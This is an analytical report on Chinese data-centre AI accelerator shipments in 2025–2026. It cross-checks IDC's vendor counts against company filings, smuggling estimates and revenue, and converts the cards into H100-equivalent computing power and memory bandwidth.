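Cambricon's total was also 116,000 cards. Most of them were most likely the Siyuan 590 (also called the MLU590), which handles both training and inference, though some could be older Siyuan models. In their September 2025 article, Patel and colleagues refer to "the Cambricon chip" in the singular when discussing demand for it, which is slight evidence that the company was selling mainly one accelerator. The expected successor is the Siyuan 690.

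### Specifications compared

In this table, italics mark inferences and a dash marks a specification without a confirmed figure. The 910B's bandwidth is estimated as half the 910C's, on the assumption that Huawei connects each die to its memory the same way in both chips.

| Product | Logic dies per package | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link speed | Intended use | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
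| Huawei Ascend 910B | 1 | 64 GB | *1.6 TB/s* | — | Training and inference | CANN |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | Similar to Nvidia's H800 | Training and inference | CANN |
| T-Head Zhenwu 810E | — | 96 GB | — | 700 GB/s | Training and inference | PPU SDK |
| Kunlunxin P800 | *1* | *At least 24 GB* | — | — | Training and inference | Kunlunxin's own, including vLLM-Kunlun |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | — | — | — | — | Training and inference | Neuware |

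*SMC-AI* used both chips and compares the 910C's link with the H800's. Link speeds are easy to misread because Zuo and colleagues quote network speeds in one direction, while Nvidia usually adds both directions together, which doubles the figure.

### Running programs written for Nvidia chips

Developers built most AI software around CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. CUDA includes an extended version of C++, a compiler that translates programs into instructions for the chip, and libraries of ready-made operations. Many AI researchers never write CUDA code themselves, because they use a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the CUDA libraries.

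A compiled CUDA program consists of instructions for Nvidia's circuits, so it won't run on the Chinese chips. A rival can get around this by compiling the same source code for its own chip. It can also put its own libraries underneath PyTorch, so that a researcher's program looks much the same but calls different code.

T-Head designed the 810E to accept CUDA source code. Alibaba Cloud's programming guide for the chip, *PPU编程指南 (v1.4)*, shows how to compile Nvidia's own example programs for it unmodified. Like an Nvidia GPU, the 810E divides work into threads and groups the threads into blocks, so programmers don't have to rethink how a calculation is organised. But Alibaba Cloud warns customers not to install packages that contain programs already compiled for Nvidia GPUs, because they can cause errors. Alibaba provides adapted versions of PyTorch and other tools instead.

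According to the guide, the 810E's software is "fully compatible" with CUDA, but the release notes list compatibility with only "most" of the commands programs use to control the chip, and with most of those in NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs. The notes also list faults that a customer could easily miss. In three consecutive versions, some multiplications of 32-bit numbers could give wrong results, and each time Alibaba Cloud postponed the fix to the next version.

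Code that compiles may still run slowly, because much of the speed comes from tuning each operation for a particular chip. One update made FlashAttention, a common language-model operation, up to 85% faster on the 810E. Another raised the average output of DeepSeek's models by 28%. The hardware hadn't changed, so early users were getting much less from their cards than the cards could deliver.

Wang (2026) reported in the DIGITIMES article *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* that T-Head had made the Zhenwu software open source by July 2026. Outside programmers can now look for such problems themselves, which they could not do when the 2025 cards shipped.

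Huawei built its own platform, CANN, which has a structure similar to CUDA's and connects to PyTorch through an adapter. Huawei also supplies tools and guidance for converting CUDA code. Zuo and colleagues write that moving existing work to Ascend is "almost friction-free", but they are describing their employer's product.

*KunPeng* reports more difficulty with the 910B. CANN lacked support for some standard PyTorch functions, including Fourier transforms, which split a signal into waves of different lengths. Those steps had to run on the server's ordinary processor, which is generally much slower for such work. *KunPeng* used an older version of CANN than *SMC-AI* did, and Huawei may have filled these gaps since. Epoch AI still considered CANN far less mature than CUDA in 2026.

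The hardware can also force changes to a model. DeepSeek designed its V3 and R1 models to use FP8, an 8-bit format for numbers with a fractional part. The 910C has no circuits for FP8, so Huawei's engineers converted R1 to 8-bit whole numbers, a step that a customer with Nvidia's H800 would not have needed. They found the converted model's accuracy comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service on 16 tests.

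Kunlunxin also works mainly through existing frameworks and adapts popular models to its chips. For *Qianfan-VL*, Baidu's engineers adapted versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, along with a separate image-processing model. Baidu Intelligent Cloud's *Deploying Qwen3 on Kunlun P800* shows customers how to run Qwen3 with vLLM-Kunlun, a version of vLLM for the chip, and how to train the model further. TrendForce cites a report that credits Kunlunxin's "CUDA-like ecosystem" with helping it win orders. "CUDA-like" is a looser description than Alibaba's "fully compatible", and developers with unusual CUDA code will probably have to rewrite some of it.

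Cambricon's platform, Neuware, has its own programming language, BANG, and an adapter for PyTorch. Programs that use only common PyTorch functions may need few changes, but developers have to convert code written directly in CUDA.

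## Checking the figures against company statements and other estimates

The press accounts don't explain how IDC estimated each vendor's shipments, so outsiders can check the figures only against other evidence. The best evidence is a vendor's own count of what it sold, which Cambricon published for 2025. Alibaba published cumulative totals for T-Head, which are harder to compare with IDC's 2025 figures. Several outside estimates exist for Huawei, but only revenue figures are available for Kunlunxin.

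### Huawei

Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at the securities firm Mizuho, forecast in about May 2025 that Huawei would ship 700,000 Ascend chips that year, including the older 910A. TechNode took the forecast from another news site, Wccftech. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. The later estimates from SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI are much closer to IDC's.

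| Source | Huawei units, 2025 | What the number measures | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mizuho | 700,000 | Forecast of shipments | May 2025 |
| Kessler | At most 200,000 | Production capacity | June 2025 |
| Patel and colleagues (SemiAnalysis) | 805,000 | Projection of shipments | September 2025 |
| IDC | 812,000 | Estimate of shipments in China | Reported April 2026 |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | Estimate of production | 2026 |

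IDC's figure of 812,000 Huawei units is 0.9% above SemiAnalysis's 805,000 and 1.5% above Epoch AI's estimate. The close match with SemiAnalysis suggests that IDC counts packages rather than dies. SemiAnalysis's number can only mean packages, because Patel and colleagues divide it by model, and 653,000 of the units are 910Cs with two logic dies each. If IDC's 812,000 were dies in the same mix, Huawei would have shipped only about 448,000 packages, and SemiAnalysis's projection would be 80% too high.

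The same SemiAnalysis article also shows how easily chips and dies can be confused. Near the beginning, it predicts that Huawei will be able to make "millions of chips" in 2025, which can't be reconciled with 805,000 unless those chips are dies. Its projection for SMIC's output that year comes to about 2.5 million dies.

IDC's figures for 2026 also make more sense as counts of packages than of dies. Every model in Epoch AI's production estimate for that year has two logic dies, so if IDC's 572,000 units for the first half were dies, Huawei shipped 286,000 packages. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units in 2026. To reach that total, Huawei would have needed to ship 1.2 million in the second half, more than four times as many as in the first. If IDC counted packages, Huawei would need to ship 928,000 in the second half, which is still a steep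 rise but much more believable.

The agreement between these estimates is weaker confirmation of the number than it looks, because none of them is accurate to 1% or 2%. Most estimates in Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, have a 90% confidence interval that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in each direction. For 800,000 units, that would be roughly 530,000 to 1.2 million. Even sound estimates with that much uncertainty should usually differ by more than 12,000 units.

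The estimates may match closely because the analysts used the same sources. Epoch AI builds its database from company statements, media reports and other analysts' estimates. SemiAnalysis's figure of 805,000 came out months before Reuters reported IDC's, so IDC and Epoch AI could both have taken it into account. Nobody has said that they did, but if so, the three figures are closer to a single estimate than to three independent ones.

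IDC counts cards shipped in China, while Epoch AI counts production, which would include exports and unsold stock. Epoch AI's figure should therefore be larger, unless Huawei was also selling stock from 2024. It is smaller, but the difference is probably too slight to be meaningful.

Kessler's estimate of 200,000 chips is harder to reconcile with the others. Patel and colleagues consider it "significantly off the mark" because they think SMIC could make over a million Ascend dies with only a few percent of its advanced capacity. However, his estimate and IDC's could both be right if he counted only chips with newly made Chinese dies, not everything Huawei could sell, though this is a guess about what he meant. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and it used fewer than 761,000 dies in 2024. Huawei would have needed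 about 1.47 million dies to ship IDC's 2025 total, assuming SemiAnalysis's mix of models. If 400,000 of those were new Chinese dies, enough for 200,000 910Cs, the TSMC stock could easily have supplied the rest.

### T-Head

Alibaba gave the first official total for T-Head in its quarterly results. According to TrendForce's *Alibaba's T-Head Reportedly Hits 470K Chip Shipments, Expands Amid Unclear IPO Timeline*, the company had delivered 470,000 of its own GPUs as of February 2026. The business news site Quartz reported that Alibaba put the total at more than 560,000 when it launched the Zhenwu M890 in May.

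These are totals since T-Head began shipping the chips, so they can't be compared directly with IDC's 265,000 for 2025. But subtracting IDC's numbers from them gives the number of chips T-Head must have shipped before 2025 if both sets of figures are right. IDC's 133,000 for the first half of 2026 averages about 735 a day. Calculated figures are in italics.

| | To the end of February 2026 | To 20 May 2026 |
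|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's running total | 470,000 | over 560,000 |
| IDC's figure for 2025 | 265,000 | 265,000 |
| Shipped so far in 2026, at IDC's average pace | *43,000* | *103,000* |
| Left for the years before 2025 | *162,000* | *over 192,000* |

The two numbers in the last row should match, but they differ because Alibaba's total grew faster than IDC's average pace. Alibaba added at least 90,000 chips between the two statements. If the earlier total is for the end of February, T-Head delivered about 1,110 chips a day, 51% more than IDC's average. If it is for the beginning of February, T-Head delivered about 830 a day, 12% more than the average.

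The two sources don't strictly contradict each other, because T-Head may have delivered chips unevenly. It could have shipped 90,000 of the half-year's 133,000 cards between the two statements and the other 43,000 in the remaining months. In that case, it would have shipped between 162,000 and 205,000 chips before 2025. The lower limit is the May total minus IDC's counts for 2025 and the first half of 2026, and the upper limit is the February total minus IDC's 2025 count.

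Even 162,000 early shipments would be a lot, equal to 61% of IDC's 2025 count for T-Head. The first signs of heavy use, in Alibaba Cloud's software notes, date from about spring 2025. Older products may not explain the early shipments, since Quartz attributes the 560,000 to the Zhenwu line, which should exclude the older Hanguang 800. T-Head may still have made large numbers of Zhenwu chips before anyone outside Alibaba noticed, as it didn't officially launch the 810E until 2026.

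Alternatively, IDC may have left out some of the chips that Alibaba uses itself. TrendForce, citing EE Times China, reports that over 60% of T-Head's chips serve commercial customers. If the true share was 70% throughout and IDC counted only chips serving commercial customers, T-Head would have shipped about 379,000 chips in 2025 and 190,000 in the first half of 2026. That would leave only about 30,000 chips for the years before 2025, and the pace in 2026 would be about 1,050 a day, within the range of Alibaba's own numbers. A share of exactly 60% doesn't work, because T-Head would then have shipped 514,000 chips in 2025 and the first two months of 2026, more than Alibaba's total.

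The arithmetic in this explanation works, but it is less clear why IDC would count that way. Many of the commercial customers presumably rent the chips through Alibaba's cloud, so the chips stay in Alibaba's data centres whoever uses them. If IDC excluded the chips Alibaba uses itself, it would probably exclude the rented ones too.

Timing could also produce a gap, because Alibaba may count a chip when the factory delivers it, and IDC only when it ships in a server, perhaps months later. Or the two could be counting different units, if some T-Head cards carry more than one chip. Not all of the cards can, because 265,000 cards with two chips each would exceed Alibaba's February total. IDC's estimate could also be too low. The available evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Ma's sources close to Alibaba spoke in February only of "several hundred thousand" chips, which is consistent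 with each explanation.

### Cambricon, Kunlunxin and the smaller vendors

Cambricon is listed in Shanghai and has to report how much it makes and sells. Its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), gives 2025 sales of 117,436 "smart chips and cards" and production of 127,673. IDC's figure of about 116,000 is 1.2% below the sales number. Almost all of Cambricon's revenue came from within China, so exports don't complicate the comparison.

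However, the category Cambricon reports is broader than IDC's. Cambricon also makes small chips for use outside data centres, and it ended the year with 857,057 units in stock, seven times its annual sales. Most of that stock must be small chips or old ones that Cambricon has written down. The data-centre products it sold cost about 24,700 yuan each to make, but its entire inventory, including raw materials, had a book value of 4.94 billion yuan, or at most about 5,800 yuan per unit in stock.

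Cambricon can't have sold many small chips, because they brought in only 3.4 million yuan. If they account for the whole difference of about 1,400 units between Cambricon's number and IDC's, they sold for an average of 2,400 yuan, which is reasonable for a small module. So IDC's count for Cambricon is very probably about right, but it isn't clear that IDC reached it independently. Cambricon published its report in mid-March 2026, more than two weeks before the Reuters article, so IDC could have started from the company's number and subtracted the small chips.

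Enflame, a Shanghai company whose main customer is the internet group Tencent, provides another direct count. It applied to list its shares in 2026, and its reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, *审核问询函之回复报告* (2026), reports sales of 66,000 accelerator cards and modules in 2025. Enflame divides this by IDC's 4 million to get a market share of about 1.7%, so it and the bank handling its share sale evidently read IDC's total as a number of cards. The reply also states that each Enflame card generally holds one chip.

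Reuters doesn't mention Enflame, although 66,000 cards would put it level with MetaX and ahead of Iluvatar's 49,500. At least one unnamed vendor may therefore have shipped more than Iluvatar, though the order of the Reuters list suggests otherwise. Enflame's cards fit within the 143,000 that IDC's figures leave for unnamed vendors, with 77,000 left for the others. If IDC missed Enflame entirely, adding it would raise the Chinese total to about 1.72 million and the Chinese share from 41% to 42%.

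For most of the other vendors, only revenue is available. Kunlunxin applied for a Hong Kong listing on 1 January 2026, but it filed confidentially, so the application gave the public no sales count. TrendForce reports that Kunlunxin's 2025 revenue was expected to exceed 3.5 billion yuan. Wallstreetcn's *Kunlun Xin is sprinting for a Hong Kong IPO* (2026) gives about 5 billion. Dividing revenue by the number of cards gives an implied price per card, which can at least reveal a badly wrong count. The table uses IDC's counts, except for Cambricon and Enflame, where it uses the companies' own. The revenue figures for MetaX and Iluvatar come from Enflame's reply to the exchange. Figures in italics are calculations, using 7 yuan to the dollar.

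| Vendor | Cards, 2025 | Revenue, billion yuan | Revenue per card, yuan | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon | 117,436 | 6.48 (data-centre products) | *55,000* | *7,900* |
| T-Head | 265,000 | over 10 (annualised, February 2026) | *over 37,000* | *over 5,300* |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 3.5 to 5 (forecasts) | *30,000–43,000* | *4,300–6,200* |
| MetaX | *66,000* | 1.64 | *25,000* | *3,600* |
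| Iluvatar CoreX | *49,500* | 1.03 | *21,000* | *3,000* |
| Enflame | 66,000 | 0.99 | *15,000* | *2,100* |

These are rough upper limits on the price of a card, since several of the companies also sell servers or other products. None is absurd. IDC's data for the first half of 2025 work out at about $8,400 per card for the whole market, including part of the server's price. Enflame's low figure makes sense for a company that sold mainly inference cards in 2025. According to Enflame's reply, cards for smaller models generally use ordinary memory or cheaper HBM to save money.

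Cambricon's average price depends heavily on which products it sells. The growth rates in its annual report imply that it sold about 39,000 units in 2024 and earned about 30,000 yuan of data-centre revenue per unit. The average therefore rose by more than 80% in 2025, probably because larger accelerators replaced cheaper products in its sales.

Kunlunxin's result is the most doubtful. Its P800 performs roughly on a par with Huawei's 910B, so 30,000 yuan per card seems low beside Cambricon's 55,000. At Cambricon's price, revenue of 3.5 billion yuan would pay for only about 63,000 cards, and 5 billion for about 91,000. IDC may have overcounted, or Kunlunxin may have sold many older, cheaper cards, charged Baidu less than outside customers, or earned more than either forecast. Ma includes Baidu among the companies that had shipped several hundred thousand chips in total by February 2026, which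 is consistent with 116,000 in one year.

Revenue also provides a rough check on Huawei's figure. Enflame's reply puts the 2025 Chinese market for non-GPU accelerators at 142 billion yuan and names Huawei, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Enflame as the main suppliers. The last three had combined revenue of at most about 12.5 billion yuan. That leaves up to 130 billion for Huawei, or 160,000 yuan ($23,000) for each of IDC's 812,000 cards. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for the better version of the newer Ascend 950, so $23,000 is somewhat high but believable. If the 812,000 were dies, the price per package would be around $41,000, about what Epoch AI gives for Nvidia's far faster B300. This supports reading IDC's figure as a count of packages, but the check isn't independent of the estimates above, because Enflame took the market size partly from SemiAnalysis.

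### DIGITIMES and the Chinese total

The forecast in DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) implies that Chinese vendors shipped about 900,000 "high-end cloud AI accelerators" in 2025, about 750,000 fewer than IDC's domestic total of 1.65 million.

The words "high-end" and "cloud" could exclude many cards. Inexpensive inference cards, such as Enflame's, and older models still on sale may not qualify. But the definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap. DIGITIMES names Cambricon, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Hygon as Huawei's competitors in this category, and IDC credits those four with about 580,000 cards in 2025. If DIGITIMES counted all of these cards and Huawei's 812,000, the total would already be about 1.39 million.

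Even a very strict definition wouldn't explain the whole gap. Excluding every 910B would remove up to 271,000 of Huawei's cards, and excluding every vendor that DIGITIMES doesn't name would remove about 258,000 more, based on IDC's figures. That leaves at least 221,000 cards unexplained. DIGITIMES would also have to exclude some cards from the companies it does name, or have lower estimates for them than IDC. For example, it may leave out older Kunlunxin and T-Head products, or put Huawei's production well below 800,000. Its public summary doesn't give 2025 figures by vendor, so there is no way to tell.

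Neither total is therefore a correction of the other. The 1.65 million figure is the relevant one for counting every Chinese-brand data-centre accelerator, and it is consistent with the sales that Cambricon and Enflame reported. The total for chips that can train or run the largest models is likely to be smaller, possibly closer to DIGITIMES's.

### Nvidia cards and the shares

The 41% share also depends on the estimate that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million cards, which is at least as uncertain as the Chinese figures. Smuggling is the best-known reason. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 280,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 110,000 to 751,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, had estimated 216,000.

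Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. It estimated how many chips left legal supply chains by collecting allegations from indictments and press investigations, then scaling them up to account for undetected cases. It also estimated how many arrived in China by multiplying the likely number of black-market sellers by the volume each one handled. The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%.

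IDC may or may not include these chips. A manufacturer that sells servers to a company in Southeast Asia would normally record them as shipped there, even if a broker later sends them to China. A tracker that relies on manufacturers' records would therefore miss the chips inside. The table shows what the shares would be if IDC missed all of these chips.

| Smuggled Nvidia cards added | Nvidia | All Chinese vendors | Huawei |
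|---|---|---|---|
| None (IDC's figures) | 55% | 41% | *20%* |
| 110,000 | *56%* | *40%* | *20%* |
| 280,000 | *58%* | *38%* | *19%* |
| 751,000 | *62%* | *35%* | *17%* |

Epoch AI's central estimate lowers the Chinese share by two to three percentage points, and only the top of its range would change the share much. 东方财富网 reports that the investment bank Morgan Stanley put China's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 35% for 2025, the same figure as in the bottom row. The match may be a coincidence, since the article doesn't specify whether the bank measured units, value or computing power.

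Nvidia's total seems too large to be explained by the advanced chips it could legally sell. Its main product for China was the H20, which the US government blocked in April 2025. Washington lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports, and according to Epoch AI, sales did not resume. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the ban, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s. Each H20 has about 15% of an H100's speed, which implies roughly 1.5 million chips at about $12,000 each.

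Even if IDC counted all of those H20s in 2025, about 700,000 of Nvidia's 2.2 million cards would have to be something else. Smuggled chips could account for all of these only if their number was at the very top of Epoch AI's range. Many of the cards were probably cheaper Nvidia products too slow for the export controls to cover. The market value in Enflame's reply, 109 billion yuan for GPUs in China in 2025, also supports this. Even if all of that money had gone to Nvidia, it would come to about $7,100 per card, well below the price of an H20.

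Enflame's reply isn't consistent about the size of the market, though. Its figures for GPUs and other accelerators add up to 251 billion yuan, but it also quotes the consultancy 灼识咨询, which puts data-centre AI products at 334 billion. Scaling the GPU figure up to match would raise Nvidia's average to about $9,400, still less than the price of an H20.

If less powerful cards make up a large part of Nvidia's total, a narrower definition like DIGITIMES's would reduce Nvidia's count as well as the Chinese one. The Chinese share of high-end accelerators could be higher or lower than 41%, and IDC's published figures don't show which.

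This may also explain why Huawei's Xu Zhijun said that Nvidia's share is hard to count and that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia. Adding smuggled cards to IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 would only have increased Nvidia's lead. For Ascend to lead, Huawei's data must have contained fewer Nvidia cards than IDC's, perhaps because Huawei ignored the cheaper ones or couldn't track all of Nvidia's sales.

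## Converting card counts into computing power

Each card adds one to IDC's total, but the Ascend 910C's rated speed is about two and a half times that of the 910B and about five times that of Nvidia's H20. Total processing performance (TPP) accounts for these differences. It is a chip's rated peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824.

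Multiplying by the bit length makes ratings in different formats comparable. Most chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so the product hardly changes. One exception is Nvidia's B300, which has a TPP of 40,000 based on its 16-bit rating but 54,000 based on its 4-bit one. The US government sets two limits on chip exports to China, one on TPP and one on memory bandwidth, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

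Dividing a card's TPP by 15,824 gives its computing power in H100-equivalents, and multiplying that by the number of cards gives the vendor's total.

### Huawei's total

Applying SemiAnalysis's projected mix to IDC's 812,000 cards gives about 659,000 910Cs and 153,000 910Bs. The usual 16-bit ratings are 780 trillion operations per second for the 910C and 320 trillion for the 910B.

- 910C: 780 × 16 ÷ 15,824 = 0.79 per card, or 520,000 H100-equivalents for 659,000 cards
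- 910B: 320 × 16 ÷ 15,824 = 0.32 per card, or 50,000 H100-equivalents for 153,000 cards

Huawei's 2025 shipments therefore come to about 570,000 H100-equivalents, with 91% of that from the 910C.

The ratings for the 910B and 910C are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales database gives 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the different versions of the 910B and 780 to 800 trillion for the 910C. Huawei's engineers seem to use a lower number for the 910C. Zuo and colleagues report the chip's output and its output per trillion operations, and dividing the first by the second gives about 1,504 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 752 trillion at 16 bits. Huawei's total is 544,000 with the lowest of these ratings and 595,000 with the highest.

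The mix of models affects the total more. With two 910Cs for every 910B, the total falls to about 515,000. The brokerage Bernstein estimated equal numbers of each, which would give 450,000, or 424,000 with the lowest ratings. Epoch AI assumes three quarters of the cards were 910Cs and arrives at 530,000, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000.

The conversion also changes the estimate of Huawei's growth in 2026. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei cards for the first half of the year, 41% above the company's half-year average for 2025. The growth in computing power depends on the mix of chips, because the new Ascend 950 has a TPP of about 8,000, compared with 12,480 for the 910C. If all the cards were 950s, they came to 289,000 H100-equivalents, 2% more computing power than the 2025 half-year average. If they were all 910Cs, they came to 451,000, or 58% more.

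### The other three large vendors

T-Head has not published a computing speed for the 810E. When it released the chip's specifications in January 2026, Yicai Global's *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip* reported only the memory and the link speed. The best basis for an estimate is the chip's successor, the Zhenwu M890. Peddie's *Alibaba's T-Head builds China's Nvidia alternative* gives the M890's speed as 0.6 petaflops, or 600 trillion 16-bit operations per second. According to Chen's *Alibaba's T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance*, the M890 has three times the performance of the 810E, which would put the 810E at about 200 trillion operations per second.

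That estimate could be too high. Wccftech's *Alibaba Targets NVIDIA Hopper With Zhenwu M890 AI Chip* repeats the 0.6 petaflops (600 trillion operations per second) but calls it comparable to Nvidia's A100, which has an ordinary rating of 312 trillion. Chipmakers sometimes quote a doubled rating, 624 trillion for the A100, that applies only when half the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip. If T-Head's figure is also doubled, the 810E's ordinary speed is about 100 trillion.

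It could also be too low. Yicai Global describes the 810E as better than the A800 and comparable to the H20, and a chart on Chinese state television also implied parity with the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba's AI chip goes head-to-head with Nvidia H20*. These comparisons are probably about memory, because the A800 calculates more than twice as fast as the H20, and no chip could match the H20's speed while beating the A800's. But if the 810E does calculate as fast as an A800, its rating is at least 312 trillion.

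For Kunlunxin, the calculation uses TechInsights' rating of 345 trillion for the P800 and assumes that all 116,000 cards were P800s. The low end of the range assumes that half were older Kunlun 2 cards.

Published ratings for Cambricon's Siyuan 590 conflict. Epoch AI found a TPP of 4,493 attributed to Bernstein, an 8-bit speed of 512 trillion operations per second (a TPP of 4,096), and a 16-bit speed of 345 trillion (a TPP of 5,520). The 16-bit figure appeared on a slide reportedly from a talk by the company's co-founder. The table uses 4,493, the middle value, and assumes every Cambricon card is a 590. Figures in italics are calculations or assumptions.

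| Product | Cards, 2025 | 16-bit rating, trillion per second | H100-equivalents per card | Total H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910C | *659,000* | 780 | *0.79* | *520,000* | *501,000–533,000* |
| Huawei 910B | *153,000* | 320 | *0.32* | *50,000* | *43,000–62,000* |
| T-Head 810E | 265,000 | *200* | *0.20* | *54,000* | *27,000–84,000* |
| Kunlunxin P800 | 116,000 | 345 | *0.35* | *40,000* | *28,000–40,000* |
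| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 116,000 | *281* | *0.28* | *33,000* | *30,000–40,000* |

Huawei supplied 62% of the four vendors' cards but about 82% of their computing power. T-Head shipped more than twice as many cards as Kunlunxin, but the two could have supplied equal computing power if the performance of T-Head's 810E is at the low end of its range.

Estimating Huawei's share of all domestic computing power requires an assumption about the smaller vendors' 341,000 cards. If those cards averaged the same performance as the 810E, Huawei had about 74% of the computing power, compared with 49% of the cards. Its share drops to 61% if the smaller vendors' cards were as fast as a 910B and every uncertain rating and mix is set at the end of its range least favourable to Huawei. The opposite assumptions give 83%. With the central estimates for the four large vendors, Huawei's share of computing power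 would fall to 49% only if the smaller vendors' cards averaged 1.35 H100-equivalents each, and no Chinese vendor was shipping a card that fast.

### Memory bandwidth

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the prompt, and because all the words are already there, the chip can process them together. The chip uses each number it fetches from memory in many calculations, so its calculating speed limits how fast this stage runs. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters again, along with stored results from the earlier text, so its arithmetic units spend much of this stage waiting for data.

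Suppose the parameters take up 50 GB. A 910B, with a memory bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s, can read them 32 times per second, so it can generate at most 32 tokens per second for a single user, however fast it calculates. The limit is 64 for a 910C and 80 for an H20.

Operators ease this limit by serving many users at once, because each pass through the parameters then produces a token for every user. When Zuo and colleagues allowed the 910C about 50 milliseconds per token, it handled 96 requests at once and generated 1,943 tokens per second in total. A 15-millisecond limit reduced this to 8 requests and 538 tokens per second.

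The H20 ranks last or first among these chips depending on the measure:

| Chip | 16-bit rating, trillion per second | Calculating speed relative to H100 | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Bandwidth relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1.00 | 3.3 | *1.00* |
| Huawei 910C | 780 | *0.79* | 3.2 | *0.97* |
| Huawei 910B | 320 | *0.32* | 1.6 | *0.48* |
| Nvidia H20 | *148* | *0.15* | 4.0 | *1.21* |

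Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the American limit on calculating speed, but kept its memory fast. On these numbers, a buyer training models would much prefer a 910C, while one mainly generating text might well choose the H20. Patel and colleagues consider the two chips arguably comparable, and the H20's software much better.

In 2025, Huawei shipped 659,000 cards with 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth each and 153,000 with 1.6 TB/s each, for a total of about 2.35 million TB/s. That equals the bandwidth of 713,000 H100s, which is higher than the 570,000 H100s the shipments equal in computing power.

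T-Head and Cambricon gain even more from the switch to memory bandwidth, although their bandwidths are estimates. The 910C has eight memory stacks totaling 128 GB and 3.2 TB/s, so each stack provides 16 GB and 0.4 TB/s. If the 810E's 96 GB comes in six similar stacks, it has about 2.4 TB/s. Epoch AI lists 80 GB for the Siyuan 590, which would mean five stacks and 2 TB/s. The P800's memory size is unconfirmed, so this method can't produce a sensible estimate for Kunlunxin.

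| Share of the three vendors' combined total | Huawei | T-Head | Cambricon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | *68%* | *22%* | *10%* |
| Calculating speed | *87%* | *8%* | *5%* |
| Memory bandwidth | *73%* | *20%* | *7%* |

Huawei's lead is much smaller in bandwidth than in computing power, and the vendors' shares of total bandwidth are much closer to their shares of cards. If cards from Kunlunxin and the smaller vendors averaged 1.6 TB/s, like the 910B, Huawei would have about 60% of the domestic total, compared with 49% of the cards.

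### Nvidia's 2.2 million cards

The same method doesn't work for Nvidia because nobody has published which models make up its total. If all 2.2 million cards were H20s, they would come to about 330,000 H100-equivalents, well below Huawei's total. If they were all H200s, which calculate as fast as H100s, they would come to 2.2 million. The Chinese vendors' total is roughly 765,000 H100-equivalents, so Nvidia's share of computing power, excluding AMD, would be 30% if its cards were all H20s and 74% if they were all H200s.

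Neither case is realistic. Nvidia sold too few H20s in China to account for the total, and many of the other cards were probably cheaper models, some of them slower than the H20.

Smuggled chips could outweigh all of these. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 280,000 chips were smuggled. They would add 280,000 H100-equivalents if they were all H100s, or about 710,000 if they were all B300s, which is more than Huawei's total. So Nvidia's share of computing power could be higher or lower than its 55% share of cards.

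### Rated and measured performance

A chip's rated speed is what its arithmetic units could do if they were never idle. The best published measurements of how close the 910C comes to its rating are from June 2025, when Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on 256 of the chips in a CloudMatrix system. A single die reached 77% to 83% of its rated speed when multiplying large tables of 8-bit numbers. On the model's attention step, which relates each token to earlier ones, it reached 65% of its rated calculating speed and 84% of its memory bandwidth. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek's own software on Nvidia's H800 were 67% and 90%.

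Running the whole model, each 910C processed 5,655 prompt tokens per second, against 6,288 for an H100 running SGLang, a widely used open-source program. The 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second and the H100 2,172, though the H100 was handling more requests at once. The 910C therefore reached about 90% of the H100's speed in both stages, while its rated computing power is 76% to 81% of the H100's. But Huawei's engineers had tuned their software for this one model and took the Nvidia results from other people's tests. Compared with the fastest H800 results that DeepSeek published, the 910C processed prompts at 72% of the speed and generated text at 84%.

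DeepSeek's own test was less favourable, with the 910C reaching 60% of the H100's performance, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Blablová and Rahman convert this to 593 trillion operations per second, about 80% of the 910C's rating. That figure is probably too high, because they take 60% of the H100's rated speed, and the H100 itself reached only 700 to 750 trillion in tests they also cite. Sixty percent of that is 420 to 450 trillion, or less than 60% of the 910C's rating. Neither they nor McGuire, who also cites DeepSeek's test, says what workload it used, so it may not contradict the results from Huawei's engineers.

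If the 910B falls short or does better in the same proportion, using DeepSeek's 60% would reduce Huawei's 2025 total from 570,000 H100-equivalents to about 430,000, and using the 90% from Huawei's engineers would raise it to about 650,000. This range is wider than the one from all the disagreement over ratings.

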